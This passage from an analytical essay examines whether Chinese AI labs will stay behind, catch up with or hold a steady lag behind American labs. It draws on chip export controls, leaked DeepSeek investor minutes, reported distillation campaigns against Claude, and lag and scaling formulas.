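- **Access to chips:** they would have to stop smuggling, prevent Chinese labs from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.
- **Access to models:** they would have to stop what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which labs use fraudulent accounts to collect a model's outputs in bulk and train on them.

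Anthropic gives examples of the first channel. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the export rules cover the sale of chips but not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that route, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper.

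Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at a lag of 12 to 24 months, but it cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an elevenfold shortage gives a lag of about 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would require a shortage of about a hundredfold. Anthropic also expects progress to accelerate, which would shorten the lag from any given shortage. The upper half of the range therefore depends on its other claims, that running fewer experiments and agents will leave Chinese labs with worse methods and that a ban on distillation will stop them from borrowing better ones.

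The company has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. The measures it supports would limit its competitors' access to chips, protect its models from imitation and promote American AI abroad. Its paper is a useful statement of the position, but its estimate of the lead comes from an advocate and depends on policies that governments had not adopted.

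### What Chinese lab leaders say about chips

Liang has complained about chip bans since at least 2024. In an interview that year, he also estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He thought weaker model designs and training doubled the compute they needed, and poorer use of data doubled it again. He wanted DeepSeek to close that gap. But he said the real difference between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that innovation in China lacked confidence and organisation more than capital.

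Two years later he reportedly put compute first. Minutes of a meeting with DeepSeek's investors leaked in July 2026, and Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes him as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." Differences in talent, models and applications all came down to compute, he said. According to the minutes, DeepSeek:

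- trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and hopes to narrow that to three to six;
- has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months;
- gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the American companies' compute;
- couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

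Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives a lag of six to 18 months for China's industry as a whole and also names compute as the main reason. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote about them.

If the figures are genuine, they support Amodei's view of efficiency. Matching the leaders' results 12 to 18 months later with a twentieth of the compute implies that efficiency rose seven- to 20-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole field falls within that range, so DeepSeek's methods would be improving only about as fast as the field's.

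Compute may not explain the whole gap between Chinese and American labs. In The Low Down's transcript of a meeting, Liang says the gap in post-training is mainly due to a lack of high-quality labelled data, and that the bottleneck is time, more than money or chips. American labs started earlier, and he expects China to have largely dealt with the problem within a year. But he also says in the meeting that DeepSeek can't afford as much expert labelling as American labs buy, which isn't entirely consistent with his claim that time matters more than money.

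Liang was talking to investors in a round that raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), 20 billion of it from Liang himself. DeepSeek wanted the money for an expansion that included more computing capacity, so he had a reason to tell investors that the company lacked compute. But a founder who wants a high valuation has little reason to exaggerate how far behind the company is, and DeepSeek's public report on V4 put that model only three to six months behind the frontier, a much smaller gap than the one in the minutes. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang's frustration over the leak was one reason DeepSeek suspended its next funding round, which suggests that he didn't intend the remarks as a public appeal.

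Lin said at the January summit that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. He gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. But he thought that rich labs waste chips, and that scarcity forces poorer ones to design their algorithms and infrastructure together.

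Other speakers gave different reasons for China's position. Tang Jie's stated reason for warning of a widening gap was that most American models are closed, so China's success with open models makes the gap look smaller than it is. Press reports often put this warning next to Lin's remarks, but Tang is sceptical of scale. In the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he calls brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, named chip production as a bottleneck but worried more about a shortage of people willing to take risks on unproven ideas.

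A company's public statements about chips may also strengthen its case for government support at home or looser controls abroad. Chinese officials and state media instead say that the controls are futile, and Anthropic suspects they may say so in the hope that Washington will drop them. Lin's remark about delivery commitments is better evidence than these general claims because it describes a specific effect of the shortage and matches what one would expect of a cloud company with too few chips.

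### Why the lag hasn't visibly widened

Since the first chip controls in 2022, supporters of this view have predicted that Chinese labs would fall further behind, but Epoch AI's record since 2023 shows no clear increase in the lag. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (September 2026) reported that the gap was narrowing and named efficiency as a reason.

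One of Amodei's predictions has also fared badly. In January 2025 he argued that R1 succeeded partly because labs had only just begun to spend on reinforcement learning, so for a while several companies could make good reasoning models cheaply. He wrote that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending grew. Yet in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached a level that American models had passed only about five months earlier.

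Defenders reply that Chinese labs have not yet faced the full shortage. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in early 2025, which Amodei guessed was a third to a half of what a major American lab had. He thought they included H800s bought before the US banned them in October 2023, H20s that were still legal, and probably some smuggled H100s. CSIS estimates that China bought 790,000 H800s and similar chips before the ban. At the growth rates in the table, a two- or threefold shortage would produce a lag of two to ten months, and Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind. On this account, R1 is weak evidence of what a lab could do under a severe shortage.

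The leaked minutes are hard to reconcile with that reply. If DeepSeek had the equivalent of only 20,000 such chips in mid-2026, and most were new, it probably had far fewer than 50,000 when it trained R1. Either the early report overstated the number, the minutes are wrong, or DeepSeek lost access to chips it once used. If the early report was wrong, DeepSeek came close to the frontier despite a much larger shortage than Amodei assumed.

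The second part of the defence is that smuggled chips, rented foreign chips and distillation make a lab's real shortage smaller than its official one. The third is that the shortage takes time to have its full effect. CSIS argues that China can assemble enough chips to match American training runs for some years, but that this approach "will hit a wall in the long run", when a single model needs millions of chips, which it expects by 2030. Amodei expected that need to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but hardly $100 billion worth. On his timeline, the effect should be visible about now, several years earlier than on CSIS's.

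Each part of this reply has some merit, but it doesn't fully explain the current figures. At the twentyfold shortage reported in the minutes, the table gives a lag of 11 to 26 months. Liang's figure of 12 to 18 months falls within that range, but CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is below it. Either effective compute is growing even faster than 30-fold a year, or DeepSeek's real shortage is smaller, or followers benefit from leaders in ways that a comparison of chips leaves out.

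Amodei, CSIS and Anthropic don't name a result that would count against the argument. If they attribute every short lag to leaks and every long one to successful controls, no result could count against it. But their reasoning implies some tests. The clearest counterexample would be a Chinese lab that reached a new level of capability before any American lab while using much less compute, counting rented and smuggled chips. A weaker one would be a lag that stayed at around eight months for another two or three years while the compute shortage, counted the same way, grew several times larger. That test also requires measuring the capability gap, because if progress speeds up, an eight-month lag means a larger difference in ability.

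Tighter enforcement would also test whether leaks have kept the lag short. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. If the United States largely stops this distillation and closes off foreign data centres, and the lag still doesn't lengthen within a year or two, leaks can't have been what kept it short. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That would still be within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. A sustained lag above that range would be the first clear sign of the widening that this side predicts.

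## The case that the lag stays steady because followers learn from leaders

A third group expects Chinese labs to keep following at roughly the present distance. In this view, each American advance reduces the resources Chinese labs need for their next one, because they can see what worked, read about the method or train on the new model's answers. This keeps them from falling further behind but doesn't help them take the lead.

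The lag could also correct itself, because a lab has more to copy when it is far behind than when it is close. It would speed up as the gap widened and slow down as the gap narrowed. The lag also has a minimum length, since a follower can't learn from a model before that model exists. If a Chinese lab needs two months to study a new American model and collect data, three to train its own and one to test it, it will be six months behind however fast the leader moves.

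Epoch AI comes closest to holding this position. It describes the lag of Chinese models as roughly constant and thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. But it attributes the constancy mainly to a compute gap that hasn't changed much, and it expects Chinese models to fall back if that compute gap grows. The blogger scaling01 fitted trend lines to both countries' ECI scores and found no point where they cross. One of scaling01's explanations for China's rapid progress is that followers can see from the frontier which direction to take. Anthropic treats a steady lag of a few months as the danger in its second scenario for 2028, in which Chinese labs keep their access to American models and chips.

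### Knowing what works

The easiest thing for a follower to learn from a leader is that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has a breakthrough, others put effort into reproducing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

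A follower saves money by skipping the leader's dead ends. If a leader tries ten equally expensive approaches and one works, a follower that knows which one worked spends a tenth as much. In practice, a product launch shows the result but reveals little about the method. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the search.

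Published methods are easier to copy, but they help leaders too, and Chinese labs publish more than their American rivals. Researchers who change jobs also carry knowledge in both directions. Epoch AI therefore doubts that either channel can offset a tenfold shortage of compute. Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one) favours the follower much more clearly, because the leader has less to gain from a weaker model's answers.

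### How distillation works

In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student model learns the teacher's probabilities. The teacher might give one possible next token a probability of 0.7, another 0.2 and a third 0.1, and training pushes the student towards all three numbers. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for this. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outside labs instead collect the teacher's text and train the student to predict it. They can use a teacher in several ways:

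- **Full answers:** The student learns to reproduce good solutions. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found their paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).
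- **Reasoning traces:** These are the intermediate steps, which show the student how to reach an answer. OpenAI and Google hide them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.
- **Grades:** The student attempts a task and the stronger model scores the attempt, which gives reinforcement learning its reward. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way too. In Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the objection is that such grading is messy and that Chinese labs couldn't afford the strongest American models for it at scale.

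Distillation saves compute because reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to learn from. A model that solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts has to generate about 1,000 answers to get one good example. A teacher model that succeeds half the time has to generate about two, and it runs on another company's chips. Once the student has trained on enough of the teacher's examples to succeed, say, one time in ten, it can improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

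Distillation can work with little data. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) reports a notable improvement in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

Access to a closed model substitutes for some of the chips a lab can't buy. According to Interconnects, getting into a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

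### Why students tend to fall short

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their scores, as reported by Epoch AI, on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
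| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored three points below R1 on MATH and more than nine below it on GPQA Diamond. It uses almost as many parameters per token as R1 but has only about a twentieth as many in total. Worked examples probably transfer a way of reasoning better than knowledge, which a model mostly gets from its own pretraining. OpenAI's "mini" models are also weak on tests of factual recall.

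Model size explains less about Chinese flagships, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even a large student model learns only from the questions someone asked the teacher. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn that distillation makes models more alike and can weaken them on complex or unfamiliar tasks. The leader can also withhold its best model from students, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

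Most importantly, copied answers don't replace reinforcement learning. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives reinforcement learning a starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' outputs. R1-Zero supports this argument, because DeepSeek trained it to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no copied reasoning to start from. It was less efficient and its output was somewhat odd, so distillation saved effort but wasn't essential.

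### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of similar extraction through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The last column of the table assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for all four labs, the range Lambert assumed for Moonshot and MiniMax.

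| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is the behaviour the steady-lag argument assumes.

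OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs and was using new methods to avoid detection, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Z.ai and StepFun to the companies accused of distillation and called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of all six companies' strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.

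None of the six companies answered requests for comment on that advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman called it a deliberate attack on China's AI development. A US official told Reuters that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) argues that an earlier White House memo on distillation aimed to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests.

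American companies disagree about how far to restrict distillation. In a July letter, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others called it an essential technique and asked for targeted legal remedies instead of broad restrictions, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Meta releases open models that it trains partly by distillation.

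Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic uses the accusations to defend export controls. Outsiders can't inspect either company's logs. Still, it is hard to doubt that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, because researchers at Alibaba and elsewhere describe doing it in their own papers. Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the country's labs depend. The numbers of exchanges measure how much data the labs tried to collect, not how much their models gained from it.

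### How much distillation adds

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert is closer to the second view. In Interconnects, he compares the combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax, 150 to 400 billion tokens, with the 20 billion that Olmo 3 used for a similar stage, and concludes that so much data could meaningfully improve post-training. He still doubts that distillation is crucial or that anyone can easily measure its effect in months. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges made a negligible difference. By the rough estimate above, they come to nearly as many tokens as distilling R1 required. But the models distilled from R1 started with little skill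 in long reasoning, so the same amount of data would improve a model like V4 much less.

US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, according to Caixin Global. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar accusation in July. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Lambert thinks that training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no impact on K3. Moonshot could have added some of those outputs late in post-training, but hardly enough to account for a model of K3's size and breadth.

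Epoch AI offers the most useful independent estimate. It weakly guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broad capabilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less. The evidence is mixed:

- Qwen models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models that had used several times more pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude more on MATH. Gains on single benchmarks probably exaggerate the general effect.
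- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so sixfold is an upper limit for its contribution.
- Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although the smaller model does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

The lag formula converts this guess into months. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far while the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the lag falls by log(3) ÷ log(10) = 0.48 years, or about six months. With the twentyfold compute shortage described in DeepSeek's leaked minutes, the lag would fall from about 16 months to 10, or to seven if distillation gave a fivefold gain. CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro lies between these two results, so distillation could explain why the lag is shorter than a comparison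 of chips implies.

DeepSeek is an awkward example, however, because it had by far the fewest exchanges of the four labs that Anthropic accused. The US agencies say it also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok. If that use was small too, something else must explain most of V4 Pro's short lag.

### What happens if the channel closes

American labs are now trying to cut off this supply. Anthropic looks for prompts that repeat a pattern across many accounts, shares what it finds with other companies and has tightened identity checks. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without harming ordinary customers. The US agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web points out that this could also give innocent customers worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese labs already test the quality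 of what they collect to detect such measures.

If the safeguards work, the three positions lead to different expectations:

| Position | Soon after the channel closes | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency can close the gap | Some delay while labs build their own data | The lag shrinks again |
| Limited compute keeps labs behind | The lag grows by about six months, if distillation gave a threefold gain | It keeps growing if the chip shortage does |
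| Followers learn from leaders | The same increase if distillation was the main channel, little change if it wasn't | The lag settles at a new level |

The first year may therefore not separate the second position from the third.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, expects distilled models to hold up poorly as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Beren expects no massive slowdown, because China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, as paid specialists do for American labs. Chinese labs use American models mainly because that is much cheaper and quicker.

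The first result favours Kratsios slightly. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. But this is a poor natural experiment because it concerns a single model, the explanation comes from one anonymous person, and GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of the model GLM-5.4 is built on, which could also cause delays. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on November 19, so that rule could also explain any further delay.

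Comparing labs would give a better test. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026), an essay on the site Interconnected, describes visits to most of China's leading labs, including the three that Anthropic named in February. Xu says independent labs distil because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can draw on data from their other businesses. If he is right, effective safeguards should slow Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai more than Alibaba. But Anthropic has accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign of all, which weakens the contrast. Alibaba also reportedly trains in foreign data centres, so the new chip rule could slow it for a different reason.

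Chinese labs may never completely lose the ability to learn from other models. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open training data have had trouble switching to stronger teachers. Chinese labs can therefore learn from models that anyone can download, even if they lose access to Claude and GPT. Those models can help a weaker lab catch up with the best Chinese labs, but they contain less of the leading American labs' newest advances.

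### What copying can't explain

If Chinese labs only copied, their models should rarely beat the ones they copied. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. It also led every other model, including Fable 5, in an outside contest for building web pages. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gives an example from April, the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

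Such results don't rule out distillation. A lab can discard a teacher's bad answers, combine several teachers and then improve the student through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet at one point overtook the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good internal distillation from Opus. But when a student passes its teacher, some of the gain comes from its developer's own work, which undermines the idea that followers can never lead.

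American labs also learn from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American lab, began fine-tuning its Inkling model on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia is an investor arguing for more open American models, and Thinking Machines isn't one of the leading labs. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO among original ideas from labs with little compute, and says large labs still follow published research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom disclose their methods, so it is unknown how much they take from Chinese papers.

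Kimi K3's overall record fits the steady-lag position better than its results on individual tests do. Moonshot's own list of benchmarks included no serious mathematics tests, and when Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

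## Whether efficiency can stand in for scale

The three positions differ on how much of a chip shortage better methods can offset. The lag formula quantifies this difference, but the result depends heavily on how fast the frontier advances and on whether a small lab gains as much from a new method as a large lab does.

### From a compute gap to a lag

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year and is R times the follower's. The backward-looking lag, L, is then the time the leader took to grow R-fold. In L years the leader grows by a factor of g to the power L, so:

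g^L = R, and therefore L = ln R ÷ ln g

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year and that pretraining efficiency grew 2.83-fold. Together they make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, which gives these lags:

| Situation | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold chip gap, same methods | 10-fold | 11 months |
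| Tenfold chip gap, follower's methods three times as efficient | 3.3-fold | 6 months |
| Leader's advantage rises to 18-fold | 18-fold | 14 months |

If the follower's methods are three times as efficient as the leader's, its lag shrinks by almost half, but only while it keeps those methods to itself, which is hard for a lab that publishes them, as DeepSeek does. Removing the lag altogether would require methods ten times as efficient as the leader's. If the follower instead gets each new method six months late, and methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold gap in chips becomes a gap of about 17-fold in effective compute, and the lag reaches 14 months even if the chip gap doesn't grow.

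The follower's lag stays constant if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stays constant, and it lengthens only slowly if that ratio grows. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, the lag lengthens by 1.4 months a year. Even if the leader's advantage doubles every year, the lag lengthens by only 3.3 months a year. The uncertainty in a single model's ECI score can amount to five months of progress, so a slowly widening gap could go unnoticed for years.

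For a given compute shortage, faster progress means a shorter lag, so the choice of g matters. The 12-fold figure leaves out efficiency gains in post-training. Epoch AI's best guess for all efficiency gains, about tenfold a year, would raise g to about 41 and cut the lag from a tenfold shortage to seven months. Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year gives lags from 13 months down to five for the same shortage.

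Researchers know the growth rate of effective compute only roughly, so the same observed lag can support the case for efficiency or the case for compute. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a lab eight months behind has about a fifth of the leader's effective compute. If that lab has only a tenth of the chips, it must have gained a factor of two from better methods, distillation or some other advantage. If effective compute grows 41-fold a year, the same lag implies a 12-fold shortage, which the lack of chips roughly explains without any such advantage.

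### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that both labs are on the same scaling curve, so that equal effective compute produces equal capability. Reinforcement learning weakens that assumption. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all.

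OpenAI's record suggests that this once worked in Chinese labs' favour. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the data as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. If so, DeepSeek-V3 was trying to match a pretraining standard that had hardly moved since 2023. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from post-training, which still took little enough compute for DeepSeek to follow. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so Chinese labs now have to match a rising standard at the stage that takes the most compute.

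The growth rate isn't constant either. The frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared, but Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training gained only six a year. A ten-point gap equals a lag of less than nine months at the faster rate and 20 months at the slower one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. A Chinese lab could therefore have a short lag in areas where reinforcement learning works well and a long one elsewhere, even with the same chips.

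The formula also assumes that both labs put the same share of their compute into their main model. Denain and Wu estimate that the share of research spending that went to final training runs was more than twice as large at MiniMax as at OpenAI. If a lab with OpenAI's share had ten times the research compute of one with MiniMax's share, its final runs would be only about four times as large. The lag would then be seven months instead of 11. But the lab with less compute would have gained those four months by running fewer experiments, which would probably slow later improvement in its methods.

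### Whether new methods work better at large scale

The argument that efficiency can replace compute is weaker if the best methods improve efficiency only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group at MIT, tested this by trying to account for an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from an older design called the LSTM, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts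 models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to only 76 times.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how the advantage changed with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the fitted curves to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3×10²² operations gave the following gains:

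- **Switching from LSTMs to transformers:** 352-fold
- **Balancing model size and training data better:** 3.7-fold
- **Changes that help equally at every scale:** 2.6-fold

Multiplied together, they come to about 3,360-fold, most of it available only in large training runs.

That supports the view that limited compute keeps Chinese labs behind. In the extreme case, recent methods would work only at the leader's scale, so the follower could catch up only by getting more chips. If chips grow fourfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 20 months behind, compared with 11 months if the methods helped everyone equally. Chinese models have on average been much less than 20 months behind, which counts against the extreme version.

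The finding also applies less directly to Chinese labs than it may seem. Both scale-dependent changes are old and public, and Chinese labs already use them. When the MIT researchers removed several post-2017 improvements from a transformer, its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as before, so those improvements help small and large models about equally. DeepSeek also isn't a small developer by the study's standard, since V3 took about 260 times the budget used in the extrapolation. Scale dependence matters for the lag only if a method works much better at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²⁴, and the experiments used far less compute than either. The researchers add that they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the difference.

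An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much could depend on this. In the usual model, capability is the quality of a lab's algorithms, A, multiplied by its training compute, T. The appendix considers an extreme alternative in which algorithms help only up to the level of a lab's compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100, a lab with 100 units of compute scores 10,000 and a lab with ten units scores 100. A tenfold gap in compute becomes a hundredfold gap in capability, and better algorithms don't raise the second lab's score until it gets more chips.

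But the same appendix offers another explanation for the MIT results. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers were building ever larger ones. In that case, a lab with few chips would look for different methods and might find some that work well with little compute. This resembles the argument that scarcity makes Chinese engineers inventive, although neither paper tests it.

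### How much compute it takes to find new methods

A lab also needs compute to discover new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total operations and hardware capacity used to develop each one. Developers could still have produced half of them if total operations had been capped at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or if hardware had been capped at eight H100 chips.

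This is good evidence for the efficiency case. Even a Chinese startup has thousands of chips, so it can explore far more than Barnett's strictest caps allow. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubles each year, but frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year. A follower whose compute more than doubles annually could therefore run more such projects over time.

Counting innovations treats them all as equally valuable, however. In the MIT study, two changes accounted for most of the gains, so a lab that missed a few important innovations could lose most of the benefit. According to the study, a method that works best at large scale may also look unimpressive in a small test, and a lab without the compute for a larger test might discard it. Barnett's figures show that labs can still invent a lot with limited compute, but not that a follower can out-invent a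 leader who has the same ideas and more chips to test them on.

### Similar performance despite a longer lag

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, belong to the same MIT group but are more optimistic about developers with little compute. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Loss depends on effective compute, C:

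loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. The richer developer gets close to that limit first and then has little left to gain, while the poorer one keeps improving as hardware and algorithms improve. The next table shows the gap in loss, calculated from their formula, and the backward-looking lag at the same growth rates.

| Years after both start with $1,000 | Richer developer's compute advantage | Gap in loss | Lag |
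|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | 46-fold | 0.20 | 17 months |
| 5 | 580-fold | 0.18 | 29 months |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.09 | 58 months |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, while the time lag keeps growing. After ten years, the model trained with less compute predicts text almost as well as the one trained with more, yet it is nearly five years behind. Chinese labs could therefore catch up in performance without catching up in time.

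How soon this happens depends on the scaling law, which estimates how loss falls with compute. An older estimate puts the peak at about ten years. Among real models, Gundlach and colleagues found that those within a fixed price range had moved closer to the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, because a system that learns from its own attempts isn't just getting closer to a fixed body of human text.

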